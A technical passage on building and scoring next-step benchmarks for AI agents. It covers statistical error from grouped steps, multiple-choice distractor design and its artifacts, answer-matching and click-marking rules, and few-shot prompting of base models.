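When Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error became 3.05 times as large. It became 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 250 math problems in several languages, and 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, a reading test that has only three or four questions per passage. From these results, the simplified formula gives correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

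AgentNetBench's 1,208 steps come from only 100 runs, or about 12 per run. If the steps were independent, a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about ±2.7 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. A correlation of 0.3 between steps in the same run would widen the margin to about ±5.6 points. These margins apply to one model's score. To compare two models on the same items, Miller recommends calculating the error from the difference between their scores on each item, still grouped by run, because models tend to get the same items wrong. The 1.67-point gain in the *T2T Technical Report* needs this kind of test to show whether it is more than chance.

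Resampling gives the same kind of correction without a formula. The analyst draws runs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and includes all of a run's items each time it is drawn. The analyst calculates the score, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses 1,000 rounds of this procedure for measurements on the steps of agent runs. *EgoIntent* (2026), which tests how well models predict what people in videos will do next, resamples its 32 source videos instead of its 320 steps.

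A run is sometimes too small a group to resample. APTBench's web-research runs came from two agents working on a shared pool of questions, so several runs may concern the same question, in which case an analyst should resample questions rather than runs. T-Eval's 23,305 cases come from 553 requests, an average of 42 per request, and its counts suggest that it tests most steps twice, once in plain text and once in JSON.

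Dependence between items from the same run also weakens the case for using every step. With a correlation of 0.3, four items from one run carry as much information as about 2.1 independent items, and 45 items carry as much as about 3.2. The limit for a single run is about 3.3, however many items it supplies. To get a more precise score, a builder would do better to collect more runs than to take more steps from each, even though new runs take work to check.

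## Writing multiple-choice questions from a recorded step

After cutting a run, a builder has to turn the recorded next step into a question that a program can mark. The recorded step is rarely the only good one. After the first search in the Abkhazia run, an agent could search for Badra Gunba's education, search for a general biography or open one of the pages it had just found. If a model could answer freely and were marked against the recorded search, it would be penalized for choosing either of the other two steps. Builders therefore often list a few possible steps, including the recorded one, and ask the model which is best.

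*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this format in general terms, using the set A of all acceptable answers to a question. When A is large, it is difficult to decide whether a freely written answer belongs to it. Multiple-choice items show one member of A and several distractors from outside A, so a program only has to check a letter. In a next-step item, A contains every acceptable next step given the task and the history. The builder does not need to list all of these steps, but must make sure that none of them is used as a distractor.

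Qin and colleagues describe a slightly weaker requirement for APTBench, that the recorded step must be the best option. A distractor could then be an acceptable step as long as it is worse than the recorded one, but someone has to decide what counts as worse. For example, an extra search might waste a step or prevent a mistake.

### Where the wrong options come from

For web research, Qin and colleagues gave a language model the question, its verified answer, the run so far and the recorded next step, and asked for five steps that the agent should not take. The rules depend on the type of step:

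- If the recorded step is a search, a wrong option may open an irrelevant page, move on to the next subtask too early, repeat a search that has already succeeded or end the task.
- If the recorded step opens a page, a wrong option may open an unrelated page, skip the page and search for something else, repeat an old search or end the task.
- If the recorded step ends the task, a wrong option may keep browsing or searching.

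A wrong option for any type of step may also pair the right plan with a faulty tool call, such as one with a misspelled parameter name. The instructions forbid wording that reveals the error, so an option should read "ending the task" rather than "ending the task prematurely".

Wrong options are easier to create by rule when each option is a whole plan. For software setup, a language model moves a step ahead of one it depends on, leaves out an essential step or adds a harmful one. For research reports, a program edits the standard outline to produce six wrong versions. Two have sections and subpoints in the wrong order, two have subpoints under the wrong sections, one lacks some subpoints and one has irrelevant additions.

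Bug-fix planning items need no new text, because their distractors are plans from later in the same run. For items about choosing a fix, language models write patches for a real bug, and Qin and colleagues keep the ones that fail to resolve it. They also keep model-written tests that fail to reproduce the bug. There is better evidence that these distractors are wrong, because the patches and tests have been run. But some patches may fail for trivial reasons, such as a formatting error that a model could spot without understanding the bug.

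A builder can also collect mistakes that agents would make and use them as the wrong options. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) did this for WebRewardBench, a test of models that score web agents' actions. Each of its 776 steps, from 220 tasks, pairs a human expert's action with four rejected actions sampled from three language models. The model under test scores all five actions and gets the step right if it scores the expert's action highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

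An action that differs from the expert's may still be right. For example, an agent searching for a camera can click on the search box first or fill it in directly. Kim and colleagues removed such actions with rules for each action type, then checked the remaining actions by hand. They acknowledge that the rules alone cannot guarantee that every rejected action is wrong.

Sampling distractors from a model can also put that model at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini supplied some of the distractors, and when it scored actions without a checklist of the task's subgoals, it was right on only 6% to 16% of steps across the benchmark's four parts. GPT-4o, which supplied none, was right on 26% to 38%. GPT-4o-mini may have scored its own suggestions above the expert's, though tied scores could also have lowered its result. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which also supplied distractors, was right on 20% to 32%, so any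 such effect differs between models. Comparisons between models that supplied distractors and models that did not are doubtful until someone measures this effect.

### Options for one step of the Abkhazia run

The second step of the Abkhazia run, when the agent knows who won but not where he studied, illustrates the rules for web research. The wrong options in this table are invented, but they follow APTBench's rules.

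| Option | Plan | Tool call | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find where Gunba studied | Search for "Badra Gunba university education" | Recorded step |
| B | Read about the vote count | Open a report on Gunba's 54.73% of the vote | Irrelevant page |
| C | Find out who won | Search for "Abkhazia 2025 election winner" | Search that has already succeeded |
| D | End the task | End the task | Stopping without an answer |
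| E | Find where Gunba studied | Search for "Adgur Ardzinba university education" | Right plan, wrong search terms |
| F | Find where Gunba studied | Search with a parameter called "query" when the tool expects "text" | Right plan, malformed call |

A small change can turn a distractor into an acceptable answer. The first search also returned an article on who was who in the election. If option B opened that article, it could be a good choice, because profiles of candidates often mention their education.

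The wrong options also differ in how much damage they would do, but choosing either D or F loses one point. In a live run, option F would probably produce an error message, and the agent could correct the call at the next step. Option D would end the run without an answer.

### When a wrong option is acceptable

The danger is greatest at the last step of this run, where the reference action is to end the task even though the search results name two universities. Stopping is reasonable, but so is opening one of the biographies to check, especially if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

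When Qin and colleagues ask a language model to write distractors for a search or browsing step, they tell it to avoid other actions that might be correct. Their instructions for stopping steps omit this warning, even though they require distractors that continue browsing or searching. They also list contradictory evidence from different sources as one situation in which an agent must adjust its plan. An agent that responded to such evidence at a stopping step by continuing to search would be marked wrong.

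A builder could fix this item by telling the model to stop as soon as the results support an answer, or by removing the browsing options when sources appear to conflict. Otherwise, the item partly measures whether a model stops as readily as the recorded agent did.

Distractors taken from later steps have a similar problem. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the correct plan is to rerun a script that reproduces the bug, and one wrong option is to check whether the changes affect other tests. The recorded agent did this later, but many programmers would be happy to do it first. Agents also repeat themselves, so a later plan may be nearly identical to the correct one. The final step of a run has no later steps to supply distractors, so this method can't produce a question about when to stop.

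*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) converted 23 datasets of images and video into four-option questions about agents' work. The conversion produced many ambiguous items. In one item, the task was to delete a Lyft account on a phone, and the intended next action was to tap the Lyft icon. Another option was to open the list of all apps, which also leads to Lyft. Both answers were valid because the question didn't specify the shortest route.

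Language models screened the candidate items for such faults and removed about 45%. Human annotators then rejected about 60% of the rest as ambiguous, incorrect or too easy. About 22% of the candidates reached the final set of 1,000 questions, some after repairs. The number of ambiguous items can't be calculated from these figures, because annotators also rejected items for being too easy. But the figures show that human reviewers may still want to discard many items after an automatic check.

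Ordinary exams have the same problem when language models write the extra options. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, with up to ten options per question instead of four. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit both exams, and flagged 10% of the MMLU questions and 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions as having distractors that were also correct. In one question, the correct answer for the change in an element's atomic number was "zero", and a distractor read "does not change". The audit is imperfect, since the best model matched human judgments of writing faults only about 82% of the time.

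If 22% of the items in a test had a second correct option, and a perfect solver chose between the two at random, it would score 89%. The missing 11 points would look like room for improvement, and some models might gain or lose points just because they tend to pick one wording.

### Finding the answer without the question

An item is too easy if the reference action looks different from the distractors, because a model can then pick it out without understanding the task. Researchers test for this by showing a model the options without the question.

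Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test with four language models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a situation. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three benchmarks with human-written correct answers and model-written distractors, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

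Training helps a model find such clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's model-written distractors made random guessing less effective but left more clues in the options. Without this training, the model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so testing with a simple prompt can underestimate how much the options reveal.

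A model that scores well without seeing the question may have reasoned about the options rather than used a superficial clue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that newer models wrote while answering from the options alone. The models sometimes picked an option because it looked odd, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC, a test of school science, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

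The distinction matters for next-step items because their options often reveal the task. Anyone can tell from the six options for the Abkhazia step that the task is to find out where the president studied. A model that infers this and picks the right search has shown some planning skill, but not that it can use the history.

These items may also contain a more mechanical clue. Options A, E and F all have the same plan, because the rules call for wrong options that pair the correct plan with a faulty tool call. A model could pick the most common plan, then reject option E because it names a different person. A random guess between the remaining two options would be right half the time, compared with one time in six for a guess among all the options.

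Distractors made by editing the correct plan have the same weakness. Suppose the correct plan is to install, download, train and test. One distractor swaps the first two steps, another leaves out the download and a third adds a harmful step. Each distractor differs from the correct plan by one edit but from the other distractors by two. The correct plan is therefore the one most similar to the others, and a model can find it without knowing anything about the project. Qin and colleagues do not report how models score when they see only the options, so their results don't show whether models use this clue.

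Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the clues that answer options give by removing the options. A model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference. On hard math problems, where a program could check the answers exactly, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the program almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale that corrects for chance). Multiple-choice scores agreed with the program much less well (0.26), mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve on their own.

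However, answer matching needs a question with one specific answer or a list of all the acceptable ones. It would work for the final answer in the Abkhazia run, "Saratov State Agrarian University". At the second step, "open Gunba's biography" would be a reasonable answer, but a matching model would correctly mark it as different from the recorded search, and it would get no credit.

### Checking the items

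A builder can first measure models' accuracy with the options alone, then add the task, and finally the history. If models reach most of their full accuracy from the options alone, the items need work. It makes sense to include a model trained on the options, given how much training helped Qwen3-4B. The builder can then read the items that models solve without the question to see whether they relied on a superficial clue or made a good guess at the task.

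Some clues to the correct answer are easy to remove once noticed. In one ARC question, the task was to pick the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat. The correct answer, a car engine, was the only option not found in a kitchen, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it for that reason without seeing the question. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer pick the correct answer from the options alone. The equivalent in a next-step item would be to avoid including one search among five options that open pages.

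The reference and the distractors should also come from the same writer, because a recorded step in an agent's own words can stand out among options from a different model. Rewriting all the options with one model would reduce this difference, but someone would have to check the rewrites. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to repair faulty questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the repairs introduced a new error in 56% to 68% of cases.

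An option's length can also hint at whether it is correct. Qin and colleagues tell the model that damages research reports to keep each version as long as the original, adding other content if necessary. They don't adjust the length of their edited outlines, so the one with missing subpoints is shorter than the correct outline and the one with additions is longer.

Some models favor a particular letter, so the correct answer should appear equally often in each position. Gupta and colleagues found that always choosing the same letter would score between 22% and 28% on their questions, close to the expected 25%. They also shuffled the options five times for five models on six of their datasets. The average score ranged from 51.7% to 57.0%, enough to reverse a close comparison. Individual models' scores may vary more than this average. Testing every item in several orders would help, but it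 requires more model calls.

These checks can't show that the reference is the best step. To test that, people with the right expertise should answer the items using the same task and history that the model sees. They shouldn't know the recorded step, because knowing it may lead them to overlook a reasonable distractor. They should also judge each option separately as acceptable or unacceptable, because two people can choose the reference and still consider a distractor reasonable. If capable people agree with the reference on only 85% of items, a model's score of 85% may be as good as the test can measure.

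### Comparing scores with chance

The number of options determines what a low score means. With k equally likely options, a random guesser scores c = 1/k on average. To put items with different numbers of options on the same scale, a builder can convert a score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The smallest model in the tests by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 53% on English web-research steps, with six options, and 27% on choosing the best of four English reports. The converted scores are 0.44 and 0.03, so the model had some ability at the first task and almost none at the second.

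The table compares several types of APTBench items across all 14 base models.

| Question | Wrong options | Number of options | Chance | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in web research (English) | Steps damaged by a model | 6 | 17% | 42% to 87% |
| Outline of a research report | Outlines edited by a program | 7 | 14% | 14% to 88% |
| Best report (English) | Reports damaged by a model | 4 | 25% | 27% to 95% |
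| Plan for setting up software | Plans edited by a model | Not stated | Unknown | 14% to 90% |
| Next plan in a bug fix | Later plans from the run | Not stated | Unknown | 27% to 61% |
| Correct fix | Patches that failed | Not stated | Unknown | 24% to 66% |
| Location of a bug | Overlapping pieces of code | 4 | 25% | 22% to 34% |
| Correct test for a bug | Tests that failed to reproduce it | Not stated | Unknown | 21% to 29% |

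The best models scored 87% to 95% on the four question types whose distractors are damaged copies of a correct answer, and no higher than 66% on the others. The damaged copies may contain clues that give them away, or the tasks themselves may be easier. Testing the models with only the answer options would help separate these explanations.

Scores on the 283 bug-location items are close to chance. A random guesser would usually score between 20% and 30%, and only Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi K2, both at 33.6%, are clearly above that range. The distractors may be part of the reason. Qin and colleagues define the correct answer as the range of lines that the official fix changed, then choose three other ranges that overlap it, so a wrong option can contain some or all of the faulty code. To get the item right, a model has to guess where the official fix began and ended, which may not be clear from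 the bug report.

The test-writing items make up 1,060 of APTBench's 3,727 software questions, and models' scores on them hardly differ. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has almost 400 times as many parameters, scored 24.9%. The 14 models average 26%. Guessing would average 25% if each item had four options, but the paper doesn't state how many there are. Whether a test reproduces a bug can depend on details that are hard to see without running it, and these models had to choose a letter immediately.

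Scores well below chance can also point to a problem. On the 200 questions about phones, computers and websites in *AgentVQA*, where chance is 25%, seven of 22 models scored below 25%. GPT-5.6-sol scored 16% without extended reasoning and 47% with it. Random guessing would rarely produce a score as low as 16%. Some distractors in this set are click positions just outside the correct button, which Gupta and colleagues included to test precision. A model that knows roughly where to click could consistently choose them.

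Near-chance items can affect a ranking even though they provide little information about the models. Two of the eight results in APTBench's software engineering average are for locating bugs and choosing tests. Seed-OSS-36B leads DeepSeek-V3 by 49.9% to 49.2% when all eight are averaged, but DeepSeek-V3 leads by 56.8% to 56.1% when those two are excluded.

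## Asking for the next action and marking the answer

A test builder can avoid the clues in answer options by leaving the options out. The model then writes the next action itself, and a program compares it with the recorded one. APTBench uses this format for 28% of its questions, which cover setup commands, bug-fix commands and final answers in web research.

A model has almost no chance of guessing a whole command at random, which makes low scores easier to interpret than in a multiple-choice test. But marking is harder, because a good answer may use different words from the reference or be a different action that works just as well.

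### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it equals the reference text and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "pip install requests", which installs a Python package called requests, the answer "python -m pip install requests" scores 0 even though it normally does the same thing.

ROUGE gives partial credit for shared words. APTBench uses ROUGE-1, which compares single words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. A common way to combine them is

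F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The table applies both rules to the final answer in the Abkhazia run, where the reference is "Saratov State Agrarian University".

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saratov State Agrarian University | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saratov Agrarian University | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
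| the agrarian university in Saratov | Yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Moscow State Agrarian University | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The wrong university scores higher than a correct answer in different words.

Qin and colleagues report both exact match and ROUGE-1 for final answers because the wording can reasonably vary. They also had a language model shorten the reference answers and standardize dates and numbers, which makes an exact match more likely. On the English questions, their 14 base models scored 25% to 45% by exact match and 39% to 66% by ROUGE-1. The two scores can rank models differently. On the Chinese questions, GLM-4.5 beats Kimi K2 on exact match (48.6% to 43.5%) but loses on ROUGE-1 (67.1% to 69.2%). APTBench's web-research average includes both scores in both languages, so four of its eleven results come from the same 350 answers.

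For commands, Qin and colleagues use exact match because a tool call needs both the right tool and the right arguments. Word overlap would be too generous. If the reference is "pip install requests", then "pip install scipy" installs the wrong package and "pip uninstall requests" removes the package instead of installing it, but each shares two of its three words with the reference and would score 0.67.

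### The 20-token limit

Qin and colleagues removed setup commands longer than 20 tokens because base models produce unstable output. Long commands are also hard to match exactly, since one different character makes the answer wrong. If a model had an independent 95% chance of matching each token, it would get 77% of five-token commands right but 36% of 20-token commands.

The length limit makes exact match more workable but narrows the test. It probably excludes many commands that start training runs, since these may need several file paths and settings. Choosing those can require more understanding of the project than installing a package does.

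Qin and colleagues do not mention a length limit for bug-fix commands. In these items, the model can use a command line, edit a file or submit its work. An edit that fixes the bug but names a variable differently from the recorded edit would fail an exact match. Kimi K2 scored highest, at 30.3%. GLM-4.5 scored 0%, even though it had the best score of all 14 models on setup commands (43.2%) and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0% on the bug-fix items. Qin and colleagues suggest that some models cope poorly with long inputs. But a zero on 241 questions could also come from a small, consistent difference in format, because exact match gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. Someone would have to read the outputs to determine the cause.

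### When the context does not determine the answer

One of APTBench's published examples is about setting up a machine-learning project. The prompt contains a seven-step plan, which begins with creating the software environment and installing the required packages, and the six commands run so far. Those commands create and activate the environment, then install two packages from the project's own folders, ending with "pip install omegaconf" and "pip install PyYAML". The reference answer is "pip install requests".

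An experienced programmer could not work out the next command from the item. The last two packages are in alphabetical order, so the next one may start with a letter after P, but scipy, tqdm and transformers would all fit. The installation might also be finished, in which case the next command would download the pretrained models in step 2 of the plan. The README lists the requests package next, but the model does not see the README.

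Items like this lower the highest score that even a perfect solver could expect. The best strategy under exact match is to write the answer most likely to be in the record. If P_i(a) is the probability that the recorded answer is a, given everything that item i shows, then

highest expected score = (1/n) · Σ max_a P_i(a),

where n is the number of items. If 30% of items were as open as this one, and the best guess matched the record 10% of the time on those, the ceiling would be 73%. If half of the items were this open, it would be 55%. Without an estimate of this share, it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains above the best score of 43.2%. The best model at choosing an overall setup plan got 90.2% of those items right, but some of the gap may come from commands that nobody could predict.

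A model could still score above this ceiling by remembering the README from its training data. Qin and colleagues reduced this risk by taking projects from recent conferences, but newer models may have seen them. A high score on open items would then be a sign of memorization.

A builder could repair the example by showing the project's import statements, which name the packages its code uses. APTBench already does this in its questions about overall setup plans. Since the order of these installations rarely matters, the program could also accept any required package not yet installed. The builder would do better to remove items that remain open after these changes.

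### Marking clicks and other actions on a screen

An agent that operates a phone or computer through its screen produces actions with a type and arguments, such as the position of a click, the direction of a scroll or the text to type. Qu and colleagues report two scores. Type match requires only the right type of action. Their "exact match" also requires the right arguments, though a click does not have to hit the same pixel as the recorded one.

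Suppose the recorded action is a click on a search button that spans 400 to 480 pixels across and 100 to 140 pixels down. A click at (470, 110) gets both scores. A click at (500, 120) misses the button and gets only a type match, while a scroll gets neither.

Type match alone can make a poor model look good when one type dominates. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that answering "click" at every step of the web test Mind2Web scores over 80% on the test's measure of correct operations, even though it fails every step that requires typing or selecting an option.

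The area in which a click counts as correct also affects the score. On the phone test AndroidControl, the *T2T Technical Report* accepts a click anywhere inside the box the phone's software records for the target element, and uses a distance limit only when no box is available. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, allows an error of 50 pixels. In a search field 600 pixels wide, a click 200 pixels from the center would still open the field. The box rule would accept this click, but a 50-pixel limit around the center would reject it. On a crowded screen, the same limit could accept a click on a neighboring button.

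### Mind2Web and AndroidControl

Much of this marking practice comes from tests of web and phone agents. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, averaging 7.3 actions per task. At each step, the model sees the task, a saved copy of the page and the person's earlier actions. It has to choose a page element, such as a button, and say whether to click it, type in it or select an option from it.

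The pages had an average of 1,135 elements, more than the researchers could practically give to a language model in 2023. They used a small model to rank the elements and kept the top 50. A larger model then chose from groups of five, each with the extra option "none", and the chosen elements went into new groups until one was left. On new tasks from familiar websites, a small version of Flan-T5 got 41.0% of steps right with this method and 17.5% when it had to write out the element itself. The larger model could not get 11% to 15% of steps right because the ranking model had left the correct element out of the top 50.

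Mind2Web counts a step as successful only if both the element and the operation are correct, including any text. A task succeeds only if every step does. In 2023, the model with the highest step success rate succeeded on 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of tasks.

Researchers were still using a version of Mind2Web with screenshots in late 2026. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) shows the model a part of the page that contains the correct element, along with up to 64 candidates that include it. This setup cannot show the correct element for another 372 steps, about 6% of the total, and the paper counts those steps as failures only in a separate analysis. Because the setup guarantees that the correct element is among the candidates, its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

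*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a collection of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps. Before each action, the demonstrator typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". Test builders can therefore ask each question in two ways. The high-level version states only the overall task, such as adding an alarm for Saturday at 6 a.m. The low-level version adds the demonstrator's description of the step, so the model only has to carry it out.

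By 2026, models had nearly solved the low-level version. Of the open models Qu and colleagues tested, UI-TARS-72B-SFT did best, matching the recorded action and its arguments on 95.1% of low-level steps and 79.4% of high-level ones. A description such as "set the hours to 6" leaves little choice of action, but the overall task often allows several good ones, so some of the high-level "errors" may be valid alternatives.

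Papers also differ in how they run the test. Qu and colleagues leave out the steps that open an app, while the *T2T Technical Report* includes them and reports 80.4% on the low-level version for its 8-billion-parameter model. *ScaleTrack* (2025) points out that some earlier studies of the high-level version described previous actions with human-written low-level instructions, which changes the information the model receives about the history.

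AndroidControl has a problem similar to the "pip install requests" example. On 567 of the 7,846 steps in the T2T evaluation, the recorded action was to wait. The T2T model matched only 20% of them, which the report attributes partly to the model seeing a single screenshot, which may not show whether a page is still loading.

### Accepting several valid actions

Even when the context is clear, marking against one recorded action can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a step has two equally good valid actions, only one of which was recorded. Model A chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and an invalid one 40% of the time, while model B chooses each valid action half the time. Model A scores 60% and model B scores 50%, although model B never makes a mistake. *GUI-Libra* (2026) analyzes such a step and notes that training can raise a model's score by making it favor the recorded action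 over other valid ones, without making it better at the task.

Deng and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting equivalent elements on the same page, but acknowledge that Mind2Web can still reject other valid routes. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) measures how common alternatives are by looking for every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks from existing tests. Two language models proposed candidates, 27 annotators corrected the lists, and three of them voted on each step. Steps had an average of 2.95 valid actions, so an agent that chose among them at random would match the recorded action only about a third of the time.

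Im and colleagues then compared marking methods for one agent on 105 of these tasks.

| How the agent was marked | All 105 tasks | 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded action per step | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Several valid actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| Live run, automatic check | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Live run, human judges | 32.3% | 17.4% |

Accepting several actions as correct brought the overall success rate close to the one human evaluators gave. Im and colleagues report "94.72% agreement" with human evaluators, but this figure matches the relative closeness of the two overall averages (34.0% and 32.3%), so it does not show that the methods agreed on individual tasks. On the tasks with the most crowded screens, the offline rate was almost three times the human one. Im and colleagues explain that the offline test credits an agent for a valid but roundabout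 action, then returns it to the shorter recorded route for the next question. In a live run, the agent would have to complete the longer route.

AgentNetBench applies the same repair to desktop computers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, selected 100 varied tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS, from a much larger set of human demonstrations. They reviewed each task by hand, removed unnecessary actions and listed several acceptable actions for each step. An answer counts if it matches any of them under these rules:

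| Action | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Click, drag or move the pointer | The position is inside a box around the target |
| Scroll | The position is inside the box and the direction is the same |
| Type text | The text is close enough to the reference in edit distance |
| Press a key or shortcut | The keys are identical |
| End the task | The model stops at exactly the right step |

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. "Quartely report" is one edit away from "quarterly report", so a rule that allows one edit would accept it despite the typo. But "2026" is also one edit away from "2025", and in a date field that mistake could make the task fail.

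The best model on AgentNetBench in 2025 was OpenCUA-32B, with 79.1%. The best system from another developer was OpenAI's computer-use agent, with 73.1%. OpenCUA-32B had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had trained it on other demonstrations from the same collection. The T2T model scored 65.2% in 2026, but it is much smaller and had no such training, so its lower score doesn't mean that agents got worse. The two papers may also have tested different steps, since Wang and colleagues report an average of 17.6 steps per task and the T2T evaluation has about 12. Wang and colleagues also found that models with higher AgentNetBench scores tended to do better in live desktop tests.

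A list of valid actions can miss some that its writers didn't think of. If a person copied a cell with a keyboard shortcut, an agent that uses the menu gets credit only if someone listed that option. *ElderBench* instead takes its alternatives from whole demonstrations. It records several people completing the same task and merges identical screens into a graph, so an agent can follow any recorded route to the end. The graph records where each alternative action leads, but an agent still fails if it takes a sensible route that no one recorded.

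### Marking by a language model

A language model can judge answers that a fixed list does not cover. Answer matching would accept "python -m pip install requests" but not a different action that also works. To accept that action, the judge has to decide whether it would help with the task, which requires much of the ability the test is meant to measure.

Models can be poor at this second kind of judgment. Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check its own proposed phone actions before they counted. Only 53% of the actions it flagged as mistakes were wrong. It corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones. A stronger or independent judge might do better, but a builder would need to test it on the same kind of items.

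Qu and colleagues tested judges on the narrower question of whether an agent's action fits the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Three models each read the reasoning and produced an action 32 times, and each model's most common action was compared with the agent's. On 648 hand-checked examples, half of them mismatches, the individual judges were right 81% to 88% of the time. A vote among the three was right 90% of the time, accepting 84% of the real matches and 5% of the mismatches. Judging whether an action is good should be harder, because the reasoning may be wrong.

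### How marking errors change scores

Marking rules make the same two kinds of error as checks on whole runs, so s and f can again stand for the shares of good and bad answers that a rule accepts. If a model gives good answers to a share p of the items, its expected score is

score = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

With the rates from the three-model vote, s = 0.84 and f = 0.05, a model that is right on 60% of items would score 52%, and one that is right on 80% would score 68%. Both scores are too low, but the order is correct. The order can change if s differs between models. Under exact match, f is close to zero, but a model that writes commands in the same style as the reference has a higher s. If s were 0.7 for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one, the weaker model would score 42% and the stronger one 40%.

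The table gives typical errors for each rule.

| Marking rule | A good answer it may reject | A bad answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same command with its options in another order | Almost none, unless the reference is wrong |
| ROUGE-1 | A correct answer in different words (low score) | The wrong name in an otherwise identical answer (high score) |
| Action type only | A keyboard shortcut in place of a click | A click anywhere on the screen |
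| Box around the target | A click on another button with the same function | A click on the wrong control inside an oversized box |
| Fixed distance from the target | A click near the end of a wide button | A click on a small neighboring button |
| Edit distance | A different search phrase that works as well | A wrong digit in a date or price |
| List of valid actions | A valid action that nobody listed | A listed action that would not work |
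| Language-model judge | An unusual action that the judge does not understand | A plausible action that fails when someone runs it |

A builder can estimate s and f by having people mark a sample of answers, then calculate p = (score − f)/(s − f). The sample should include answers from every model, because s and f may differ between models.

Full runs have marking errors too. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of OSWorld-Verified, a live test of desktop agents in which scripts check the result. The researchers read every run that the scripts had accepted, found no false successes, and then reviewed only the rejected runs. Some of those had completed the task, including one in which the agent used typed commands instead of the graphical interface. Builders who use exact match can likewise spend nearly all of their reviewing time on answers marked wrong, once they have checked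 the references.

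## Putting the questions to models before post-training

A base model only continues text, so when asked to choose the best plan, it may add another plan to the list or write a new question. To test such a model, a test builder has to arrange the prompt so that the most natural continuation is an answer.

### A prompt that stops just before the answer

The usual method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the real question. Most APTBench prompts have three examples. In a question about setting up software, each example contains a request to choose the correct plan, information about a project, the candidate plans and a closing line such as "The correct execution plan is (B)". The real question has the same layout but ends at "The correct execution plan is (". After three examples, the most likely next token is a letter. To minimize randomness, Qin and colleagues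 use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token.

Written answers work the same way. A prompt for a command ends with the marker that opens a block of command-line code, and a prompt for a final answer ends with "The answer is [". The examples close the block or bracket after each answer, which shows the model where to stop. Otherwise, the model might write a correct command and then invent a fourth example, which would score zero under exact match.

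The examples make prompts much longer. In a bug-fix item, each of the three examples includes the history of a different run, so the prompt contains four histories even though the question is about only one. Qin and colleagues use two examples instead of three for choosing the best report, where each example contains four complete reports.

Small details of the examples can affect the score. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, uses five hand-picked examples for each of ten exams. It balances their answers because a model that sees four As and one B may continue the pattern. It also puts a space before each option's letter. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so adding the space makes the option's label the same token as the answer.

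### Reading a letter or scoring the options

A tester can have the model write a letter and take that as its answer. Alternatively, the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and so on, and choose the most probable letter. This gives an answer even when the model would have written something else first, but the model still has to match the right option to its letter.

Likelihood scoring, also called the cloze format, does without letters. The tester removes the list of options from the prompt, attaches each option to the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds its text. If q is the question and a is an option made of tokens a₁ to a_n, the score is

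ln P(a | q) = Σ ln P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

Every token adds a negative number, so long options tend to lose. One correction divides the score by the number of tokens or characters. Another subtracts the option's score after a bare cue u, such as "Answer:", which allows for wording that is improbable in any context:

ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u).

The table applies these rules to two options from the second step of the Abkhazia run, with invented probabilities.

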